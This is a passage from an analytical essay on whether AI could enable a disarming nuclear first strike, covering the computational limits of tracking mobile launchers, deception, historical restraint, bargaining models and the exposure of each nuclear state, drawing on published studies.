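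The attacker can test many parts of the strike, though. If tracking software estimates a submarine's location and predicts when it will return to port, a satellite can check whether it arrives on time. Hundreds of correct predictions would be real evidence that the tracking works in peacetime. The US Navy gathered such evidence when it followed Soviet submarines. But these checks don't show how crews would behave in a crisis, or whether the attacker could locate every submarine and launcher within the same few minutes.

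Cyber weapons are harder to test. Winter-Levy points out that trying one on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to build a copy of the network to test on, and the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original.

Fearon accepts that AI could improve the simulations that planners use instead of tests, but thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the resulting forecasts were better or badly misleading. People can trust a weather forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain if it rains on about nine in ten of those days. An AI could build a similar record on missile failures or ship movements, but not on first strikes. A president might think there was a one-in-ten chance that the AI's whole analysis was wrong, and that the attack would then have only a 50 percent chance of success. If the AI forecast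 a 99 percent chance of success, the president's own estimate would be about 94 percent.

Leaders have sometimes used new weapons without a full test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design, because its physicists were confident it would work. But Japan could not have destroyed an American city if the bomb had failed, whereas the target of a failed disarming strike could retaliate with its surviving nuclear weapons.

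### What no amount of intelligence could predict

Fearon objects to debates in which superintelligence can do anything that the laws of physics allow, because someone can then answer every proposed defence by imagining a new ability, and no policy makes sense. Fearon instead tries to list things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as predicting the result of a coin toss that it can't observe.

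The crew of a mobile launcher could make its route unpredictable by tossing a coin at each fork in the road. After ten forks there would be 1,024 possible routes, and knowing the habits of other crews wouldn't help software guess which one the crew had taken. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that no level of intelligence could predict certain events far in advance. Measurements always contain some error, and in a chaotic system even tiny errors grow until the prediction is wrong.

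These limits apply to prediction rather than observation. An attacker who can see the launcher by satellite doesn't need to guess what the crew chose at random. The attacker also needs to know only where the launcher will be when the missile arrives, perhaps ten minutes later. Acting at random therefore protects a crew mainly when the attacker can't see the launcher.

Fearon admits having no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system, or a country's leaders. Fearon suggests that losing nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in that case. Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to set aside abilities that people can't yet imagine. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but that didn't make them unlikely. Like their comparison with gorillas, this argument is a reason for caution rather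 than evidence that a particular attack would work.

### Whether some problems are too hard for any computer

Geist makes a stronger claim, based on theoretical computer science. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors into one picture, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues that parts of this task are so demanding that no computer could finish them in time. According to Fearon, Geist thinks this may be true even of quantum computers. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and Alvin Moon, is a broader study of the limits that computation and physics place on AI.

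Matching vehicles between satellite images shows where the difficulty comes from. If one satellite photographs 20 similar lorries on a road and another photographs 20 lorries there half an hour later, there are more than two quintillion ways to pair the lorries between the two images. But a standard method can find the most likely pairing in a few thousand steps.

With three or more images, the problem can become much harder. The software may have to evaluate each vehicle's whole path, because two sightings that fit together well may not fit with a third. Problems of this type are called NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

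With known methods, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of vehicles. If each extra vehicle doubled the number of steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 vehicles. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more vehicles in the same time. This is why Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, warns against assuming that faster chips will solve the problem. Extra sensors can rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but they also add data to process.

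Lin also explains why the task may not be hopeless. A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns its hardest cases, and most real cases may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Lorries spread across a large country would often be far enough apart for software to distinguish them easily. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI because its results mainly concern methods that must work for every possible input.

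An attacker can't count on easy cases, because the defender influences which cases it faces. For example, a defender could send launchers and lorries through the same tunnels and bring them out in a different order. Lin says the designers of the attacker's system would have to understand the situation well enough to promise that a commander would never face a worst case. That would be hard to promise when the defender is trying to create one.

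### When an approximate answer is good enough

An attacker may not need the best possible answer. For some hard problems, there are fast methods that guarantee a result within a certain factor of the best one, and Lin gives the example of a factor of two. Whether that would be good enough for a first strike depends on what the software is approximating.

Suppose an attacker would need to list at least 100 places to cover every launcher. If software guaranteed a complete list of at most 200 places, the attacker would waste up to 100 warheads, but the attack could still succeed. A guarantee to find at least half the launchers would be useless for a disarming strike, because the other half might survive. An answer can also score almost as well as the best one while pointing to the wrong vehicles.

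Even the best inference from the available data can be wrong. If a launcher and an identical-looking lorry enter a tunnel and come out separately, no computer can tell which is which unless some sensor picks up a difference. With ten such tunnels, an attacker that guessed would identify all ten launchers only about once in 1,000 attempts. It could instead hit all 20 vehicles, but if the defender used nine lorries for every launcher, it would have to hit 100. A faster computer would not provide the missing information or the extra warheads the attacker would need.

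Geist's computational argument therefore seems too strong as a general claim. Winter-Levy is also unsure about going that far. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a very intelligent AI would be more likely to get round the assumptions behind a hard mathematical limit than to break the limit itself. For example, an attacker that stole the defender's records of its launchers' locations would not have to work them out from satellite images, but it would need to know whether the records were genuine.

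### Why more data may not reveal a deception

Geist's argument about unreliable information doesn't depend on the speed of computers. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted a report. Lin explains that analysts need a theory of what might be false and why in order to decide which evidence to ignore. Any further data they look for to support the theory may also be unreliable.

Military leaders have often expected better sensors to overcome such problems. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. In 2026 American officials still had trouble counting Iran's missiles.

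In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist expects AI to help the side that is hiding. One of the book's main ideas, which Karadeniz (2025) singles out in a review, is a "fog-of-war machine" that would use AI to create confusion. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that such a machine might insert false pictures into a satellite feed, give misleading inputs to software that looks for launchers, or direct underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Winter-Levy adds that a state could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI that a rival trained on them.

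The defender has one clear advantage, which is that it knows its own weapons. Lin says the defender can simulate an attack and test its countermeasures. But its tests are also uncertain, because it has to guess how well the attacker's AI would see through them. A state far behind in AI might produce fake images that fooled its own software but not its rival's. Physical decoys are less exposed to this risk.

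An attacker can use deception too. The Modern War Institute imagines AI producing convincing fakes of important people in a nuclear chain of command. A false message from a trusted commander might keep crews in their garrisons for a few critical minutes. Geist shows that AI can create more confusion, but not that the confusion will always protect the victim.

Deception can deter an attack only if the attacker suspects it. Even a rumour of decoys might create that suspicion, whether or not the decoys exist. If the victim hid 20 launchers so well that the attacker never suspected them, they would survive to retaliate but would do nothing to prevent the attack. A president who received reports as confident as those of the aircrews hunting Iraq's Scuds might order a strike that better-informed advisers would have opposed.

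### What Fearon means by well-postured forces

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence of disarming a state with "well-postured nuclear forces". Such a state has invested in several kinds of weapons that can survive an attack, or in one very secure kind. The conclusion does not cover every nuclear-armed state, or a state that keeps its forces unchanged while its rival's AI improves.

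Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the retaliation an attacker should expect. The threatened state would then take countermeasures, but how quickly would depend on its politics and institutions. Lin finds it absurd to think a nuclear state would do nothing while its weapons became vulnerable. Winter-Levy is more cautious because the Soviet Union was slow to protect its submarines and may not have known how exposed they were.

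An attacker therefore has the most reason to doubt that a first strike would work when the victim knows what the attacker can do and has had time to respond. It has less reason to doubt this if its AI has advanced suddenly and in secret. Even then, Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time to test a new system and change their plans before relying on it. Having to rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the victim would slow them further.

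### Why the United States didn't attack during its monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, and some people urged it to do so before its monopoly ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

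According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not attack because they doubted that the public would tolerate it, didn't want another war, and didn't want the world to see their country as the aggressor. These reasons suggest that a leader might refuse to use even a reliable first strike.

The United States also had a military reason not to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s. It had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the bombing to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a major American policy paper of 1950, rejected a preventive attack on moral and military grounds. American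 restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence of what a leader would do if an attack could win a war at once.

The 1950s are a better test, because the American arsenal grew enormously while the Soviet Union could still do little direct damage to the United States. President Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether the country might have a duty to start a war before the danger grew, but he publicly dismissed preventive war the following year. Even so, an attack would not have been safe, because the Soviet Union could have devastated America's allies in Europe.

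The United States had a clearer opportunity against China. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no nuclear weapons until October 1964, and a small attack on its facilities might have been enough to cripple the programme. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. The operation they rejected was far smaller than a disarming strike on a modern arsenal. Its likely consequences included a wider war in Asia, though, so the decision doesn't prove that moral restraint alone was enough to prevent an attack.

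The end of the American nuclear monopoly shows how hard it can be to know when an advantage has gone. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test, according to the Modern War Institute. Even so, some senior American officials didn't believe, or didn't want to believe, that the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to the essay, there would probably be no comparable sign that a rival had built a superintelligence. An attacker could therefore strike without knowing that it had already lost its lead.

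### The nuclear taboo and the number of dead

Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders avoid using nuclear weapons both because they fear retaliation and because they have come to see using them as unacceptable. If she is right, leaders who could strike first without fear of retaliation would still have a serious reason not to.

Pimpale thinks accurate, low-yield weapons could weaken this obstacle. Pimpale estimates that a whole counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and leaders have accepted that many deaths in other wars. The estimate is optimistic for a large arsenal with targets near cities, because the published fallout calculation behind it covers only five isolated sites. Pimpale also assumes that people object mainly to the number of deaths.

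Surveys of Americans suggest that many would support using nuclear weapons if they seemed useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people about a possible American attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear attack when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed.

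Sagan and Valentino tested the effect of civilian deaths in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents imagined a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and support was only about eight percentage points lower, at about 48 percent, if it would kill two million.

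On this evidence, reducing the expected deaths would make a nuclear attack somewhat more popular, but a promise that it would work or save American soldiers might matter more. This partly supports Pimpale's view that the taboo could fail, though for a slightly different reason. It also suggests that the public never objected as firmly as the idea of a taboo implies.

The surveys are a poor guide to what a president would do. Respondents risked nothing by choosing the bomb, and neither scenario involved a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A president planning a disarming strike would have to weigh the danger of retaliation, and would need officers to carry out the order. Winter-Levy thinks leaders may also hesitate because they can picture a nuclear war much more clearly than the consequences of losing a race to build advanced AI. Fearon guesses that a deliberate attack outside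 a crisis is unlikely, since few political goals would justify the risk, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

### Whether an unused advantage brings leverage

Pimpale expects nuclear primacy to give a state bargaining power even if that state never attacks. Conversely, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the AI race will not "rule the world".

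To use its advantage as a threat, though, the leading state would have to convince its rival that the advantage exists. If it revealed that it could track every submarine, the rival would change how its submarines operated, while keeping quiet would preserve the ability to attack but add no bargaining power. The US Navy chose to keep its trailing of Soviet submarines secret. A missile shield is easier to use to pressure a rival, who can see it anyway.

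Fearon describes a dispute between nuclear states as an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. In a simple model of how a better first strike could affect the bidding, a leader should accept a risk of war up to about V/C. Here V is what the leader would lose by backing down and C is what the leader would lose in a nuclear war, measured on the same scale.

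| | Loss from backing down (V) | Loss from nuclear war (C) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state, no special advantage | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Leading state, partial damage limitation | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Leading state, near-complete damage limitation | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Rival that cares more | 20 | 100 | 20% |

In this example, halving the damage from retaliation isn't enough to outbid the rival, but cutting it by nine-tenths is. A partial advantage may therefore bring leverage in some disputes and none in others. Each side's beliefs also matter. If the rival doubts that the leading state can limit the damage, it may keep bidding until one of them makes a mistake.

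The historical evidence on this question is divided. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear states since 1945. After allowing for factors such as conventional military strength, it found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to get what they wanted. Kroenig's explanation is that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, which resembles the auction.

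Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), a study of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something, such as give up territory. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and those by other states about a third. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made these threats more effective.

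The two studies measure different things. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear states and counted success in defending a position as well as in changing one. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands for change, many of them made to states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig's 52 observations come from just 20 crises and include both sides of each confrontation, so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would. Sechser and Fuhrmann's records can miss cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it.

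Neither study settles how much a reliable disarming strike would be worth. A state can have ten times as many warheads as a rival and still be unable to destroy all of the rival's weapons. The two studies contain few cases, if any, in which a leader was confident that their state could do this to another nuclear state.

A large advantage can achieve little, as North Korea shows. Its population is about 7 percent of America's, and Winter-Levy puts the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Lantis and Fearon both see no noticeable effect of American nuclear superiority on North Korea's weapons programme or its other policies.

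North Korea resisted American pressure even before its first nuclear test in 2006, when it could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. It could still have answered an American attack with conventional artillery and missiles within range of Seoul. The government also had more at stake than the United States did. If Kim Jong Un believed that giving up nuclear weapons would lead to the fall of the regime, backing down might seem as bad to him as a nuclear war. In the model, V would then equal C, and no advantage on the other side would be large enough to make him back down.

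## Which nuclear states are most exposed

A nuclear state's exposure depends on its own forces and on who might attack it. North Korea has resisted American pressure for decades, but that resolve would not protect its missiles in an attack. Britain usually has only one missile submarine at sea, although its main nuclear rival, Russia, is weaker in AI than Britain's allies are. Pakistan has far more launchers to hide, but it borders its rival, India.

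The warhead figures in the table are Kristensen and Korda's estimates of usable stockpiles in January 2026. Distances are between capitals, although a submarine could fire from much closer. Israel, the ninth nuclear state, has about 90 warheads and no nuclear-armed rival.

| State | Warheads | Main ways of protecting them | Warning of an attack | Main rival and distance | Access to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
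| Russia | 4,400 | Silos, mobile launchers, 13 submarines (most usually in port) | Satellites and radars | United States, 7,800 km | Mostly foreign open models |
| United States | 3,700 | Silos, 14 submarines (eight to ten usually at sea) | Satellites and radars | Russia, 7,800 km; China, 11,100 km | Leads |
| China | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, 6 submarines (usually one at sea) | New satellites and radars | United States, 11,100 km | Months behind the leader |
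| France | 290 | 4 submarines (at least one at sea), aircraft | Partly from allies | Russia, 2,500 km | American models and a domestic industry |
| Britain | 225 | 4 submarines (at least one at sea) | Radar, and American satellites | Russia, 2,500 km | American models and a domestic industry |
| India | 190 | Mobile launchers, aircraft, 3 submarines (occasional patrols) | Some long-range radars | Pakistan, 700 km; China, 3,800 km | Foreign models and a growing industry |
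| Pakistan | 170 | Mobile launchers, aircraft | Limited | India, 700 km | Mostly foreign models |
| North Korea | 60 | Mobile launchers, tunnels | Limited | South Korea, 200 km, with the United States | Open models, few chips |

Analysts have modelled whole attacks on Russia and China. For North Korea and Pakistan, the best-known studies cover only parts of an attack, or the attacker's intentions. Conclusions about Britain and France have to come from the size of their forces and how they operate. None of these models includes an attacker with a large lead in AI, so any estimate of how much such a lead would help the attacker is inference.

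### China before its build-up

In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 of them in silos. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, calculated that if the United States had found all the silos, it would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying every missile inside. The attack would take ten submarine-launched missiles or 40 land-based ones. If American crews could detect which of their own missiles had failed and launch replacements, the chance would be at least 90 percent.

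The other 25 or so Chinese missiles were on mobile launchers, and their safety depended on how China operated them. China kept their warheads in a central store and six regional ones. In a crisis, it would have had to move the warheads by road or rail, with armed escorts that American satellites might recognise, and an attacker could have struck the tunnels and bridges along the way. Glaser and Fetter still thought China could keep the missiles safe if it sent enough armed launchers into the field and spread them over a large area.

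They also asked how far an attacker would have to reduce the retaliation to make a difference in an all-out war, and gave a range. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. If these were 200-kiloton explosions over the centres of America's largest cities, they would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of its GDP. The upper end is the equivalent of 40 one-megaton weapons, which could kill about a fifth of the population. Beyond that, more warheads would add relatively little damage. By this standard, AI that helped the United States cut a Chinese retaliation from 400 warheads to 200 would achieve almost nothing, but a cut from 40 to five would count as real damage limitation.

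Glaser and Fetter advised the United States to give up trying to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear attack. They thought the effort would feed an arms race and make both sides quicker to act in a crisis, while adding little to American security. They gave this advice partly because they judged that the United States and its allies, especially Japan, could stop China from winning a major conventional war. That is less certain after another decade of Chinese military growth.

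In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. Because China had lived with this for decades, Wu concluded that its leaders must set a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the idea behind this standard "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China doesn't have to be sure it could retaliate, as long as the attacker can't be confident of destroying China's entire nuclear arsenal.

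A state that deters attack only because its attacker doubts it can destroy every weapon has a particular reason to fear AI. In the simple survival formula, if an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 weapons, at least one would survive about two times in three. If AI raised the chance of destroying each weapon to 99.5 percent, at least one would survive only about one time in ten. A state with hundreds of survivable weapons could withstand that change, but China in 2010 might not have been able to.

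### What China's build-up has changed

The table compares Glaser and Fetter's figures with Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026.

| Chinese forces | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | About 20 | About 343 |
| Mobile launchers that can reach American cities | About 25 | About 132 |
| Submarine missiles that can reach the continental United States from waters near China | None | Up to 72, on six submarines |

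China's new silos mean that an attacker would need far more warheads. At two warheads per silo, the United States would have needed about 40 in 2016 and would need 686 today, about half of the roughly 1,370 it has on ballistic missiles. Kristensen and Korda assign only about 150 warheads to the 320 newest silos, but an attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to hit them all.

China's silos are still easy to find. If each American warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, two per silo would leave only three or four silos intact on average, and some of those might be empty. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that by relying on silos China has left its near-term forces much more vulnerable than the number of weapons suggests. It cites Israel's attacks on Iranian missiles and Ukraine's on Russian bombers, which are better evidence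 about mobile launchers and bombers than about silos. But the silo calculation supports the conclusion unless China launches its silo missiles on warning.

Dispersed mobile launchers are much harder to destroy. In the earlier example of a moving launcher, an attacker with fast image analysis and continuous radar needed 12 warheads to cover 360 square kilometres. At that rate, 132 launchers would require about 1,580 warheads, and the silos would bring the total to about 2,270. The United States could reach that number only by loading warheads it now keeps in storage. It has about 2,700 warheads for its land-based and submarine missiles, so it would have only about 430 left to deter Russia. Loading the stored warheads would no longer break New START, which limited American and Russian deployments until it expired in February 2026, but it would take time and China might notice.

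This calculation combines real force numbers with illustrative delays, so it shows only the scale of the problem. Better AI could reduce the number of warheads needed if it let each missile track its target launcher until impact. Without such tracking, China's build-up has given it far too many launchers for the United States to destroy reliably once they have dispersed.

A surprise attack in peacetime is different, because most Chinese warheads are still in storage. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, makes it unlikely that China normally hands warheads over to the military. American officials have told the researchers privately that submarines on patrol do carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this. Each Chinese submarine has 12 missiles, so if the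 boat at sea is armed and survives the attack, China could retaliate with about 12 warheads, slightly more than the lower end of Glaser and Fetter's range. If the boat is unarmed, China might have nothing to retaliate with except whatever armed silo missiles it launched on warning.

The submarine's new missiles also help protect it. The older JL-2 could not reach the continental United States from waters near China, so a submarine would have had to sail past American sensors into the Pacific. The JL-3 has a range of more than 10,000 kilometres, which lets the submarine threaten the western United States from protected waters.

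China's arsenal is still growing. According to the Center for Global Security Research, the Pentagon's estimate tripled from 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the current estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also point out that American intelligence has overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's 2020 estimate. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would need to produce more for a much larger arsenal.

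China's larger arsenal may already make its leaders feel safer. The think tank CNAS (2023) ran two war games about Taiwan in the summer of 2022. The teams playing China felt that a larger and more varied arsenal gave them a secure second strike, and they were more willing to make nuclear threats. The games are evidence of how American players think Chinese leaders might behave, not of how many weapons would survive a first strike. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2022) rates the risk that a conventional war between the two countries would accidentally turn nuclear as extremely low, provided both sides show restraint. That judgement depends partly on China's forces being able to survive an attack, so it would be weaker if AI made launchers much easier to find.

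### Russia

Russia has a much weaker AI industry than China but seven times as many warheads. About 1,800 of its warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. If an American attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, about 90 would survive on average. To reduce the average to ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.4 percent across silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines.

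Russian submarines carry about 704 deployed warheads. Two of the 13 boats are usually in long refits, which leaves an average of 64 warheads on each of the others. An attacker that destroyed everything except one of these boats would still face more warheads than North Korea owns. Russia also stores about 1,800 warheads for shorter-range weapons. Most of these could not reach the United States, but they could destroy European cities, so an American president would have to consider the danger to allies if a strike only partly succeeded.

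None of this protection depends on Russia having good AI. Weak AI matters more where the two sides compete directly through software, such as when defending command networks. It may also make Russia slower to realise that an old way of hiding has stopped working.

Russia would be most vulnerable to a complete surprise attack, as it was in Lieber and Press's 2006 model. Its forces have improved since then. Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era land-based missiles, and its navy received the eighth Borei-class missile submarine in 2025. But the new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and the bomber fleet fell from about 67 to about 60 after Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025. Even without any bombers, Russia would still have about 1,600 warheads on missiles.

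The United States would be at least as hard for China to disarm if China took the lead in AI. China's attack submarines would have to look for American missile submarines in the open ocean, without the seabed sensors that China is building in its own waters.

### North Korea

No pair of nuclear states has a wider AI gap than the United States and North Korea. Few nuclear states have less land in which to hide weapons than North Korea, which is about one-eightieth the size of China. It has no operational missile submarines, and an attacker could fly aircraft and drones from bases in South Korea.

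South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to attack North Korea's if a launch seems imminent. Under this plan, called Kill Chain, South Korean forces would look for signs that the North was about to fire, then destroy the launchers with conventional missiles. Kill Chain is one part of a "three-axis" system. The other two parts are missile defences, which would try to stop whatever the North managed to launch, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to attack the North's leaders with conventional weapons.

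The short distance helps the attacker. A ballistic missile takes about four minutes to fly 200 kilometres, compared with the ten minutes in the earlier launcher example. With fast analysis and continuous radar, the shorter flight would reduce the area a moving launcher could reach from 360 to 140 square kilometres. But a conventional warhead has to land very close to a vehicle to destroy it, so South Korea would need to hit the launcher before it moved or track it until impact.

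South Korea has too few sensors to track North Korea's mobile missile launchers on its own. Between December 2023 and November 2025 it launched its first five military reconnaissance satellites, which together can photograph a given place in the North about every two hours. A launcher could drive 80 kilometres in that time. AI might recognise the launcher immediately in a new image, but South Korea would still need American satellites and drones to follow it. North Korea is also moving from liquid-fuelled missiles, which crews often fuel shortly before launch, to solid-fuelled ones that can fire with much less preparation.

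Most of the published evidence that North Korea is exposed comes from Lieber and Press's separate calculations of radar coverage and fallout. The claim that an attacker could successfully strike the whole arsenal is an inference from the two results taken together.

North Korea's arsenal is small, but an attacker would have many targets to check. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 90. They count more than 100 launchers for the medium-range Hwasong-7 missile and about 50 for older Scud types, but have no reliable totals for most newer missiles. Many of these missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the launchers or find out where the nuclear warheads were.

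North Korean retaliation would also fall unevenly. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile. An American president might judge that the United States could escape retaliation, while Seoul and Tokyo remained within range of North Korea's shorter-range missiles. South Korea hosts the forces an attacker would want to use, and its government would have strong reason to object to a strike with even a small chance of failure. North Korea looks like the most exposed nuclear state on technical grounds, but the threat to its neighbours' cities gives it some protection.

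### India, Pakistan and China

India and Pakistan have similar numbers of warheads, but Pakistan's forces are easier to reach. Kristensen and Korda list 36 Pakistani aircraft and 126 launchers for land-based missiles, but no operational nuclear weapons at sea. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from the launchers. The Nasr missile has a range of only 70 kilometres, so its crews would have to fire it from close to the Indian border and could not make use of most of the country's territory.

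Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that India was becoming interested in destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could fire them. India's official policy was to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and then to inflict massive damage. But it was buying more accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences, which went beyond what a state needs to hit cities. Clary and Narang also cited Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, who had written that if Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon on the battlefield, India might respond with a comprehensive strike against Pakistan's arsenal.

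Their article is mainly about what India wants and is buying. They did not claim that India could already disarm Pakistan, and they warned that an attempt to do so could make Pakistan more likely to use its nuclear weapons early. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, because more accurate missiles are also useful against conventional targets such as airfields, and India needs better surveillance to watch China.

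In May 2025, India showed how well it could hit fixed targets by striking deep inside Pakistan with conventional weapons over four days. According to Kristensen and Korda, its targets included air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. One was Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional. Perry World House calls the conflict a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

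India's strikes suggest that Pakistan could not count on protecting aircraft at known bases. They are much weaker evidence about its mobile missiles, which India did not try to find and destroy. In 2024, India approved a plan for 52 more surveillance satellites. Tracking mobile launchers took about that many in MacDonald's simulation, but those were all radar satellites designed for the task.

AI is unlikely to give India a large advantage over Pakistan soon. Neither country builds models as good as the best American or Chinese ones, and both can use the best open models. India has a much larger economy and technology industry, so it may be better at adapting those models and paying for the computers to run them, but its lead in satellites and missiles probably matters more. A missile takes about seven minutes to fly the distance between the two capitals, so Pakistan's leaders would have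 hardly any time to respond, whatever software either side had.

The AI gap between India and China is much wider. India's three longest-range land missiles, the Agni-III, Agni-IV and Agni-V, have 32 launchers and about 48 warheads in total. Its submarines can't yet make up for this small number. The K-15 missile has a range of 700 kilometres, far too short to reach China's main cities from the Indian Ocean, and the longer-range K-4 may not be ready until 2027. A China far ahead in AI would therefore have to find a few dozen long-range launchers, while an American attacker would have to find a hundred or more in China. Such an attack is unlikely, because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has no obvious reason to break that promise over a border dispute. On numbers alone, though, India looks more exposed to China than Pakistan is to India.

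### Britain and France

Britain and France each have four nuclear-armed submarines, one of which is usually in overhaul. Britain has about 120 warheads available for its submarines, and about 40 of them are on the one boat normally at sea. France has 240 warheads for its three operational boats, or about 80 each, and 50 more for aircraft. An attacker that destroyed the submarines in port would need to find only one or two at sea to destroy most of either country's deterrent.

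Maintenance problems have made Britain's position worse. Kristensen and Korda report that British patrols lasted about 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have lasted 150 to 200 days in recent years, because refits have taken so long. Fewer departures give an enemy fewer chances to detect a boat as it leaves port, but an enemy that did manage to follow a boat unnoticed could track it for longer. Long patrols also tire the crew and may have contributed to operating errors.

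France and Britain could make a disarming strike harder by coordinating. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they agreed for the first time that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated", which could include timing their submarine patrols. In the earlier example, an attacker that knew each boat's position half the time could locate a lone boat on about 180 days a year, but two at once on only about 90 days and three on about 45. Coordination would help only if the attacker also believed that France would retaliate for an attack on Britain, and Britain for an attack on France. In March 2026, President Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

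An AI gap is not yet the main danger to Britain or France. Russia is the rival most likely to hunt their submarines, and it is well behind their ally, the United States, in AI. A quiet Russian submarine waiting outside a British base would worry the Royal Navy more than Russian software would. That could change if China gave Russia its best AI for analysing sonar, since the two navies already practise hunting submarines together. Britain and France would also be in a much weaker position if they lost access to American models and intelligence.

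### Borrowed AI and borrowed deterrence

Weaker states can get some of what they lack from others, most easily by using open models. These models could help a small state find flaws in its own command network or check whether its decoys would fool image-recognition software. They would not supply satellites, classified pictures of enemy equipment or enough chips to run thousands of copies at once. A defender needs these less than an attacker, so open models probably help small states more to hide their own weapons than to find another state's.

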